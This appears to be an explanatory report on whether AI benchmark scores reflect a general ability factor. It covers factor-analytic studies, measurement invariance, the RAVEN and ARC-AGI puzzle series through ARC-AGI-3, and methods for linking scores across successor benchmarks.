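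In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the variance in test scores. Part of the difference from AI models comes from measurement error, because people get tired and their tests are short, while a benchmark can have thousands of questions. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at their six shortest tests, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.73 to 0.63, still above the 0.45 to 0.50 typical of people.

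Their tests were also unusually alike. Nine of the 12 consist of questions from MMLU, which all have the same lettered options. A model that can't reliably pick the right letter would do badly on all nine, which would raise the correlations among them. The format can't fully explain the correlations, because scores on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which are not part of MMLU, correlate with the knowledge tests at 0.83 to 0.91.

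One factor was not enough to describe the scores, even though it accounted for a large share of the variation in them. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, as in a well-known theory of human intelligence, but that model failed. The model that fitted had a general factor, a second factor for knowledge and reading, and links between three pairs of similar tests.

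In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible factor structures, using answers to individual questions by more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They tested how well each structure could tell right answers from wrong ones in held-out data. Given one right and one wrong answer, a general factor alone would identify the right one 90 percent of the time. Adding a separate factor for each benchmark raised this to 95 percent, but six separate factors with no general factor also reached 95 percent. The general factor helped explain why the benchmarks correlate, but added little to the prediction of individual answers.

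### Why the factor may not be a general ability

Suppose scores on a poetry benchmark and a chemistry benchmark each correlate at 0.8 with the computing power used in training, and have nothing else in common. They will correlate with each other at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a factor analysis will show a strong general factor. Among models trained with the same computing power, the correlation will be zero.

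Computing power could produce a general factor if a larger training run improved one ability that helps with everything. But a larger run might instead improve many separate abilities, such as poetry and chemistry, at the same time, and the correlations between benchmark scores would be the same. These correlations are also high in any sample that covers several years because, as Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task.

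Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by subtracting the score that a straight-line trend predicts for each model's release date. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so time is not the whole explanation. But this correction does not remove the effect of model size, because companies release large and small models in the same month.

Within shorter periods, the component's share rose from 79 percent before March 2023 to 92 percent over the following year, then fell to 80 percent and finally to 64 percent as models that reason at length appeared. The paper's title refers to this rise and fall, but the four periods contain only 3, 8, 7 and 4 models. Saturation could also explain the last drop, because score differences near a benchmark's ceiling are largely noise and correlate with little else.

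Krakauer also reports that after removing the first component, seven of the ten correlations among the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24 across all ten, and treats this as evidence of specialisation. But removing the component would produce about the same average for any five benchmarks with nearly equal weights in it, as these have. What remains of each model's five standardised scores must then add up to about zero, and five variables that always add up to zero and vary by similar amounts have an average correlation of about −1/4. The positive correlations that remained are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

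Shared training could also produce a general factor. Most language models have similar designs and are trained on overlapping internet text, so a model trained on more or better text tends to do better in every subject. Ilić and Gignac therefore leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement (learned expertise). They call it "artificial general ability", partly because their tests include no spatial tasks and no good measure of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

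The models in these samples are not independent cases either. Many entries on public leaderboards are adjusted copies or mixtures of a few popular models. A hundred copies of one model provide little more evidence than the original, and they give its particular strengths and weaknesses far too much weight. Ilić and Gignac discarded 85 percent of their initial 3,862 models to reduce the problem, but their last filter compared names and sizes, so a copy with a new name could pass it. Hardy and colleagues found that who contributed a model accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores, more than its architecture did, while about 40 percent was linked to size.

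The choice of benchmarks is another problem. Psychologists choose the subtests, and the people who take them usually have no say. AI developers know which benchmarks customers look at and try to improve on all of them. Researchers may also accept a new benchmark because its results agree with those of older ones. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this agreement proves little if nobody has established what the older benchmarks measure.

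Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks. In a "contingent" world, developers have to build each ability separately, and they build them all because customers demand them.

The paper offers the second component in its data as a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on this component are good at operating computers and doing office tasks but relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all OpenAI models. If one ability determined performance on every task, Anthropic's work on agents should have made Claude exceptional at mathematics too. But the component was only borderline significant, and a general ability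 can exist alongside specialities, as it does in most theories of human intelligence.

Benchmarks correlate nearly as strongly across categories as within them. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If mathematics benchmarks correlate with each other only slightly more than with programming benchmarks, their scores are weak evidence of a specifically mathematical ability. This is as much of a problem as contamination for a developer who wants to know whether a model has become better at mathematics in particular.

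### Kearns's attempt to separate ability from size

Kearns built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. The data are the results of 4,395 models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm, counting objects and keeping track of objects as people swap them. In words, the two equations are

score = loadings × abilities + error

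ability = weight × log(number of parameters) + remainder

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The error term in the first equation covers whatever affects only one subtask, such as an awkward answer format. The remainder in the second equation is the difference between a model's ability and what its size predicts.

Scores on multiple-choice questions level off near the guessing rate at one end and 100 percent at the other. Kearns therefore converts them before fitting the model:

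converted score = log[(score − guessing rate)/(1 − score)]

With two options, the guessing rate is 50 percent, so a score of 75 percent becomes log(0.25/0.25) = 0 and a score of 95 percent becomes log(0.45/0.05), or about 2.2.

An ordinary factor analysis of the unconverted scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variance shared by the subtasks. In the full model, the three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion, a proxy for size that disappears once the model includes size.

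The thesis's own figures suggest that converting the scores, rather than including size, broke up the dominant factor. When Kearns converted the scores but left size out, the three largest factors had shares of 41, 37 and 14 percent, almost the same as in the full model. Two measures of fit that penalise extra parameters were better with size included, while the usual measures of absolute fit were slightly better without it.

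Several large factors don't rule out a general ability either, because the statistical model allows the factors to correlate. In people, verbal and spatial tests also form separate factors, and the correlation between those factors is part of the evidence for g. The three factors may also partly reflect differences in difficulty between the subtasks. The first covers simple tasks such as counting objects, while the third covers tasks with many steps, and it is mainly the largest models that score high on it.

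Model size was also a poor substitute for the dominant factor. It accounted for 47 percent of the factor's variation, and adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between subtasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. Some of the remaining correlation could still reflect the scale of training, since models of the same size may have learned from very different amounts of text.

Kearns also tested how well the estimated abilities predict performance on a new task. The test left out one subtask at a time and estimated abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80 percent of scores on the omitted subtask to estimate how those scores depend on the abilities, and predicted the top 20 percent from that relationship.

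| Basis of the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Principal components | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model | 1.16 |

The difference between the last two is not statistically significant, and about 70 percent of it comes from a single subtask. The poor result for size alone is more important, because it shows that performance on a new task can be predicted much better when a model's scores on other tasks are known as well as its size. This suggests that the tasks draw on some shared abilities, at least when they are puzzles in the same multiple-choice format.

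### Do gains between generations follow the factor?

Psychologists derive g from differences among people of the same generation, then check whether score gains between generations are proportional to the tests' g loadings. AI studies usually pool models from several years, so the correlations between benchmarks already reflect the gains over time. If scores on every benchmark rise over time, pooled data will show a strong general factor, and the gains will appear to track the benchmarks' loadings on it.

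In Krakauer's data, the five core benchmarks have almost identical weights in the first component, between 0.44 and 0.46, so gains that followed it would also be almost identical when measured in standard deviations. Release date accounts for between 47 and 72 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.69 and 0.85, so the largest gain was only about a quarter bigger than the smallest. The gains therefore follow the factor fairly well, but they also helped to create it, because the models were released at different times. A fair test would take the loadings from models released at about the same time, but no period in this dataset has more than eight models.

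In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) measured gains on separate skills. They first gave six models questions adapted from the Wechsler adult test. GPT-4o scored the equivalent of an IQ of 141 for verbal comprehension and 58 for perceptual reasoning, a gap that would be extraordinary in a person. The average of the two, about 100, would not describe its ability in either skill.

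Because the models had scored at the top of some Wechsler scales and at the bottom of others, the researchers wrote a harder battery of nine subtests with 428 questions. The memory tasks use strings of up to 1,600 digits or letters. The algebra problems involve working out the weights of shapes from balanced scales, and come in one version in words and another in pictures. The researchers gave the battery to six versions of Google's Gemini, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of them, and the gain in percentage points from the first version to the last.

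| Subtest | Questions | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 184 | 95.7 | 96.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 | 4 |
| Algebra in words | 39 | 46.2 | 61.5 | 89.7 | 97.4 | 51 |
| Recognising a string of digits | 18 | 66.7 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 33 |
| Reversing digits | 18 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 88.9 | 100 | 61 |
| Sorting digits | 18 | 61.1 | 72.2 | 100 | 100 | 39 |
| Sorting digits and letters | 18 | 50.0 | 77.8 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
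| Pattern puzzles | 45 | 28.9 | 35.6 | 62.2 | 80.0 | 51 |
| Algebra in pictures | 39 | 30.8 | 28.2 | 69.2 | 97.4 | 67 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 49 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 27 |

The gains range from 4 to 67 points, but much of that range comes from the ceiling on scores. The number of wrong answers fell from eight to one on vocabulary and from 23 to ten on missing parts of pictures. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling, the vocabulary gain is 2.1 and the picture gain is 1.2, so vocabulary had the smallest gain in points but not the smallest improvement. The vocabulary figure is very imprecise because it depends on a single remaining wrong answer. A log-odds gain cannot be calculated for the four memory subtests, because the latest model made no mistakes on them.

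The gains remain somewhat uneven after this adjustment. Scores on algebra in pictures rose by about 4.4 in log-odds, more than three times as much as scores on finding what is missing. A common factor could have produced both gains only if the algebra subtest depended on it more than three times as strongly. That is possible, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues do not estimate these loadings, and six models would be too few to estimate them for nine subtests. The uneven gains therefore do not show a departure from a general factor.

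The researchers suggest that fundamental limits in the models' architecture hold back visual reasoning, but the algebra results are no longer good evidence for this. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 90 percent of the problems in words but only 69 percent of those in pictures, while the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 97 percent of both. More training on images may also reduce the remaining weaknesses, in pattern puzzles and spotting missing details. The sequence of models also mixes changes between generations with changes in size, because the Flash versions are smaller and cheaper than the Pro versions.

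### Measurement invariance between models

Even if gains did follow the factor, a fair comparison between models would still need measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues argue that nobody can assume this when developers tune their models on different data. Their example is MMLU, with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A model that gained 10 points on law could therefore lose 58 on chemistry without lowering its average.

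Suppose a developer tunes a model on legal texts and its MMLU score rises. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to say that the model's general intelligence has increased. If it has not, the tuned model now scores higher than another model of equal general ability, so invariance fails. This argument is sound for MMLU as a measure of general ability, but the law questions can still fairly measure legal knowledge. The argument shows only that different tuning can break invariance, not that it always does. The comparison would remain fair if tuning on law improved reasoning in every subject in proportion to the loadings.

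Existing experiments suggest the worry is justified. Rewriting ARC and HellaSwag questions with lettered options, for example, gave newer models an advantage until every model had the same practice. Hardy and colleagues also find that some ways of tuning a model can raise its score on one benchmark and lower it on another. A gain in a single general ability could not do this if that ability raises scores on both.

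These results cover parts of what an invariance study would examine. A full study would compare defined groups, such as models from 2024 and 2026, and test in turn whether the pattern of factors, the loadings and the intercepts are the same in both. Krakauer comes close to testing the loadings by tracking the benchmarks' weights as newer models enter the data. With four benchmarks the weights hardly moved, but each comparison shares all but one of its models with the previous one, so the weights were likely to look stable anyway. Tracking weights also does not test the intercepts, where an effect of special preparation would appear. Sühr and colleagues' worked example compares language models with people on a personality test, so it does not test their argument about differences between models.

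A convincing study would need many independent models in each group, with closely related models counted as one. Even with 50 per group, an observed correlation of 0.7 between two benchmarks is compatible with a true value from about 0.52 to 0.82. All the models would have to answer the same questions under the same conditions, and the questions would have to be hard enough for the newer group without forcing the older one to guess. Some questions would also have to be new to every model, because if both groups had trained on all of them, researchers would have no fair questions to help them detect the unfair ones.

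AI researchers could avoid some of these difficulties with an experiment that is impossible with people. They could make two copies of each of several dozen unrelated models, then tune one copy on law and the other on chemistry. The two groups would start with identical abilities, so any later difference would come from the tuning. If the law copies improved only on law questions, the gain would be specific to that subject. If they also improved on physics and programming, in proportion to each test's loading on the general factor, the result would be much better evidence of a general ability than another table of correlations.

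## Matrix-style puzzles for machines, from RAVEN to ARC-AGI

Questions about law or chemistry require knowledge, which a developer can add by training a model on more text. AI researchers have therefore also used tests based on the same idea as Raven's matrices, which require almost no knowledge. Neural networks soon learned to solve the first matrix puzzles written for them. François Chollet then designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI so that practice would help little, but scores on those tests rose too.

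### RAVEN and its answer options

In 2019 Chi Zhang and his colleagues released RAVEN, a set of 70,000 matrix puzzles with eight answer options each, generated by a computer program from a few rules. Researchers trained networks on 42,000 of the puzzles and tested them on others from the same program. The best network in the original paper solved about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for people. Later that year, a network called CoPINet reached 91 percent.

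Sheng Hu and colleagues then noticed a flaw in the answer options. The program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. If the answer is a large black triangle, for example, two wrong options might have another shape, two another size and three another colour. Six of the eight options would then be triangles, six would be large and five would be black, so anyone could find the answer by picking the most common shape, size and colour, without looking at the matrix. The researchers trained some networks on the options alone, and one was right more than 90 percent of the time.

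Their repaired version, I-RAVEN, takes three attributes with two values each and uses all eight combinations as options. Each value appears exactly four times, so a network can't find the answer by picking the most common values. Networks that saw only the options fell to about chance, and CoPINet, which saw the whole puzzle, solved fewer than half.

Another network soon solved about 95 percent of the repaired puzzles, so high scores did not depend on the flaw, though they did require training on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. In a 2018 DeepMind study of a related puzzle set, where guessing would have solved 12.5 percent, the best network solved 63 percent of puzzles like those it had trained on, but only 17 percent when the sizes, shades or numbers lay outside the range in its training data.

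### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill. A chess program can beat the world champion and be useless at everything else. Its programmers may have written the strategy themselves, or let it play millions of games against itself. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. Without its weighting terms, his formula is roughly

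intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty/(priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system already knows about the task, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations it has to handle differ from those it has seen. If one system learns a game in ten rounds and another needs ten million to play equally well, the first is more intelligent by this definition, because it had less experience and more of the situations it faced were new to it.

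Chollet defined these quantities in terms of the length of the shortest computer program that could produce the relevant information. There is no general way to calculate that length, so nobody can use the formula to score a real system. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, is instead designed to keep the denominator small and equal for everyone. Its puzzles assume only what young children know about objects, simple geometry and counting. Each puzzle gives a few examples and has its own rule, so earlier puzzles should not help much.

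### One puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker gets a new first grid and has two attempts to draw the second.

In one public puzzle, the first grid is 3×3 and the second is 9×9. In the first example, the small grid is orange except for the top left and bottom left cells, which are black. The large grid consists of nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid. The two blocks that match the black cells are completely black, and each of the other seven is a copy of the small grid. The rule is to replace every coloured cell with a copy of the entire pattern.

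Test-takers draw the answer themselves, so they can't infer it from a list of options and are very unlikely to guess it. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

### ARC-AGI-1

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating a shape or filling an area, until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored only 5 percent in 2024, although models were by then trained on a far larger scale. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) found GPT-4 far behind people on ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles in the same format.

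The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that the models failed because they could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. The foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, runs the tests and an annual contest.

Two methods greatly improved scores in 2024, and both let a system adapt to each puzzle. In test-time training, the program makes extra examples by rotating the grids or swapping their colours, then briefly trains the model on them before asking for an answer. The contest winner reached 53.5 percent this way. The second method is to have the model reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-preview, which works this way, scored 75.7 percent in December at an estimated cost of at least $20 a puzzle, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing.

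OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, which the rules allowed. The o3 it released in April 2025 was a different model and scored 53 percent at medium effort.

Human scores depend on who took the test. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97 and 98 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a larger study of 1,729 crowd workers, who averaged 76 percent on the training puzzles and 64 percent on the harder public evaluation set. o3-preview had already scored higher than the average crowd worker, though on different puzzles.

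### ARC-AGI-2

The second version of ARC-AGI, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the puzzles harder. Several rules may interact, one rule may depend on the result of another, or a shape may stand for something else. People take about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle from the first version and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

More than 400 people without special training tried the candidate puzzles, and a puzzle qualified if at least two of them solved it. The foundation bases its claim that people can solve all of the puzzles on the group's combined results, and one person taking the whole test alone would probably miss many.

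Models scored in single digits at launch, and the released version of o3 got less than 3 percent. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores over the first year. The contest winner scored 24 percent at $0.20 a puzzle. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 a puzzle. It scored 54 percent at $31 a puzzle when the company Poetiq put it inside a program that repeatedly checked and revised its answers.

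According to ARC Prize's results table, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent by November 2026, and 98.5 percent on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. Ten entries in the table share that 98.5 percent score, so ARC-AGI-1 is saturated. Contest systems, which must run offline on limited hardware, also improved. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent on the hidden puzzles.

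### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. There are 25 public games and 110 hidden ones.

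The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the model takes, the model's score for a completed level is

level score = (h/a)²

with a small bonus, up to a limit, for beating the baseline. A model that takes 40 actions where the baseline is 20 gets 25 percent. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 fifteenths of the total, and a game's score cannot exceed the share of the levels completed.

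About ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two finished it. The baseline for a level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. A score of 100 percent therefore matches the typical player who completed the level, and is well above what the typical player achieved.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40 and GPT-5.4 with 0.20. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game at the human pace would have scored 6.7 percent, so these models were failing almost immediately. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, and two weeks later ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 percent for the model of that name.

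By then, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about how to run the models. The official setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the reasoning and summarising old material when the record grew too long. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that a common setup keeps the comparison between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

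ARC Prize now publishes results for both the "standard" setup, which lets a model keep notes, and the "provider" setup, which uses the model developer's own way of preserving its reasoning.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude leads in one column and GPT-6.2 in the other. The provider column is the better guide to what these products can do, because a programmer or office worker would also want the model to keep its reasoning. The standard column is better for comparing progress over time, and even there the best score rose from under 1 percent to 81 percent in less than eight months.

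The formula exaggerates the speed of that rise because it squares efficiency. A model that finishes everything with twice as many actions as a human scores 25 percent, and halving its actions raises its score to 100 percent.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model's two best runs cost about $26,000 with the standard setup and $19,000 with the provider's, or about $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games in the hidden set. The foundation paid its human testers at most about $21 a game. More thinking saved money because the model then needed fewer moves. At medium effort with the standard setup, Astra cost $48,000 and scored only 38.6 percent.

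### Practice puzzles and familiar colours

A private test set stops models from memorising its puzzles, but a developer can still train a model on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper on ARC-AGI-3 describes a method in which a model generates new puzzles in the ARC format and tries to solve them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, most of the hidden puzzles will resemble at least one practice puzzle.

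Chollet and colleagues believe that leading models have had this kind of advantage on the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. Their evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC's colour code does. The prompt contained only grids of digits and didn't mention ARC.

The model had clearly seen ARC material, as almost any model trained on the internet would have, because ARC's public puzzles have been online since 2019. Knowing that 6 means magenta is not enough to solve a puzzle, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell how much the familiarity helped.

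Very small models are better evidence of test-specific skill. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than a leading language model, and can solve only the kinds of puzzle it trains on. It solved 45 percent of ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent of ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that in 2026 a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.7 percent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A system can therefore solve more than a third of those puzzles with little or no general ability.

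CompressARC, a program with only 76,000 parameters, complicates this conclusion. It has no prior training and learns only from the examples in the puzzle it is solving, yet it solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. By Chollet's formula, this is very efficient learning because both priors and experience are tiny, although the designers built some useful assumptions about grids into the program. But the formula averages over a range of tasks, and CompressARC handles only one type of puzzle.

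The software around a model can also be specific to the test. The foundation hired researchers to build such software, called a harness, for a few of the public games and then try it on the others. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent in one game but left it at 0 in another. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 99 percent on the public games, when the best verified score on hidden games was 7.8 percent. The two figures are not comparable, because the public games are easier and developers can study them while they write the harness.

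Deliberate preparation for a contest can produce high scores even on games that nobody has studied. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, took an open model, compressed it to fit the contest's hardware and had it keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. The system scored 87.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. It did not train on the test games, so its skill carries over to new cases within this kind of game. The contest does not test whether the system would be good at anything else.

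### Asking for the rule

A model can draw the right grid for the wrong reason. Suppose a puzzle's rule is to remove the shape that touches the edge, and in every example that shape is also the smallest. A model that removes the smallest shape will pass if the same is true in the test grid.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) checked for such shortcuts by giving ConceptARC puzzles to o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and asking for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. People then judged whether each rule captured the idea the puzzle's designer intended.

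When the grids were presented as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but the rules they stated relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did. When the grids were presented as images, accuracy dropped sharply, although the models often stated the right rule but failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability to abstract from text and understated it for images.

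The comparison with people is limited because the human rules came from an earlier study that collected them only for puzzles people had solved. The fairest comparison is therefore between rules that accompany right answers. The rule a model or person reports also may not be the one they used. The models date from 2025, so the finding may not hold for the much stronger ones of late 2026. Repeating the study with those would be inexpensive and more informative than another percentage score.

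### Do gains carry over?

If practice on ARC-like grids explained most of the progress, models that did well on one version should have struggled with the next. ARC Prize's results for eight models provide mixed evidence for this.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 22.7% | 1.9% | not tested |
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | not tested |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5% | 61.8% | 0.2% |
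| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |

Models that do better on ARC-AGI-1 nearly always do better on ARC-AGI-2, as expected from their shared format. But skill at these grid puzzles clearly did not carry over to the games in ARC-AGI-3. Mercury, Haiku and Grok are level on ARC-AGI-2 but range from 0.2 to 10.1 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 did slightly better than Opus 5 on the puzzles but much worse on the games.

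But GPT-5.6's low score is poor evidence that its reasoning was narrow. OpenAI points out that the model had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and part of its trouble with the games came from a setup that erased its reasoning. The games also require exploration and memory, which the puzzles do not. A model could have gained real reasoning ability from one version to the next and still lacked both.

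The later jump is the strongest sign of general capability in the series. The models that made it are general-purpose products, and the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones. It also watched how the models played. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 turned games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself. Astra wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it had invented, and used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. The models seem to have worked out unfamiliar games, since this behaviour is hard to explain as recall of memorised ones.

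It does not show where the models learned to do so. Astra appeared more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, so OpenAI had time to generate thousands of similar games and train on them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did. The score counts only actions within a game, not the thinking between moves or what the model learned beforehand. In terms of Chollet's formula, it measures part of the experience and none of the priors, so even a perfect score does not show that a model learns as efficiently as a person. R&D World reports that ARC Prize itself does not regard saturating the test as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games are bounded and always respond to the same action in the same way.

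### The parallel with Raven's matrices

Both tests were supposed to resist learning, but scores on both rose quickly. Dutch recruits took thirty years to gain 21 IQ points on the matrices, while the best models went from failing ARC-AGI-3 to mastering it within six months. Neither rise can be explained from the scores alone, because someone who has learned what to look for can give the same answers as a better reasoner.

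Psychologists got their most useful evidence about Raven's matrices by examining which puzzles had become easier and by teaching people the rules to see how much that helped, rather than from total scores. ARC researchers could do the same. If practice explains the gains, models should have improved most on the hidden puzzles that most resemble published ones. Developers could also train two copies of a model, one with ARC-like puzzles and one without, and compare them on the hidden set.

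Raven's publishers kept the matrix format, but ARC's makers changed theirs with ARC-AGI-3, for the first time since 2019. Practice has had the least time to raise models' scores on the day a new version appears. Developers had some warning of ARC-AGI-3, because the foundation released three of its games in July 2025, eight months before the launch. The launch scores were still all below 1 percent, though the setup probably made them too low. The next launch scores are due early in 2027, when the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

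## Successor tests and common scales across them

When the leading models find few of a benchmark's questions hard, its makers or their competitors usually publish a harder benchmark, as ARC's makers have done twice. The models score lower on the new benchmark and their scores differ more, which makes it useful for choosing between them. But progress becomes hard to track across the two tests, because nobody can tell from the percentages alone whether 40 percent on the new one is better than 85 percent on the old one.

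### Two leaderboards with the same name

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, used to rank them on a public leaderboard. The first version averaged scores on six benchmarks, which Hofmann and colleagues list as ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI), GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all six with harder ones, such as MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options instead of MMLU's four. The highest average score fell from about 80 to about 43.

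Part of that drop was a change in the arithmetic. The new leaderboard set the score for pure guessing to zero:

adjusted score = 100 × (score − guessing rate)/(100 − guessing rate)

With four options, a raw score of 62.5 percent becomes 50, and 25 percent becomes 0. The new averages were therefore lower for two reasons, neither related to the models. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* analyses the two versions in separate studies, so its results don't show how a model on the first leaderboard compares with a different model on the second.

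Developers make the break worse when they stop publishing results on old benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collects the scores developers had reported by August 2026. The table compares the scores of Sarvam-105B, an Indian model, with the best reported for any of four leading models.

| Benchmark | Sarvam-105B | Best of the four leading models |
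|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.6% | not reported |
| MATH-500 | 98.6% | not reported |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.7% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7% | 94.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 11.2% | 64.7% |

Sarvam is 10, 15 or 54 points behind leading models, depending on the benchmark. On MATH-500 it scores 98.6, so no model can be more than 1.4 points ahead.

The missing results are probably high, but Agarwal and Jain warn that an omission does not prove saturation. A developer may also leave out a benchmark because of its cost or because the result is unflattering. Claude Opus 5 had the best score of the four on SWE-bench Pro, yet Anthropic published no results for it on three other coding benchmarks. Each omission means one fewer model that could have connected an old test to a new one.

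### Putting two tests on one scale

Linking places scores from different tests on one scale. The tests must share either test-takers or anchor questions.

Suppose models A and B take an old benchmark and its successor. The last two columns convert their scores to log-odds.

| Model | Old test | New test | Old, log-odds | New, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 1.39 | −0.85 |
| B | 90% | 50% | 2.20 | 0 |

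Models A and B both scored 2.2 log-odds units lower on the new test than on the old one, so the new test is about 2.2 units harder. Model C took only the new test and scored 75 percent, or 1.1 in log-odds. Adding 2.2 gives 3.3, which corresponds to 96 percent on the old test. Model D took only the old test and scored 60 percent, or 0.4 in log-odds. C is therefore 2.9 units ahead of D, although they have never answered the same question.

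Percentages would not have worked here. A scored 50 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and B scored 40 points lower. Adding the average drop of 45 points to C's new score of 75 would predict an impossible 120 percent on the old test.

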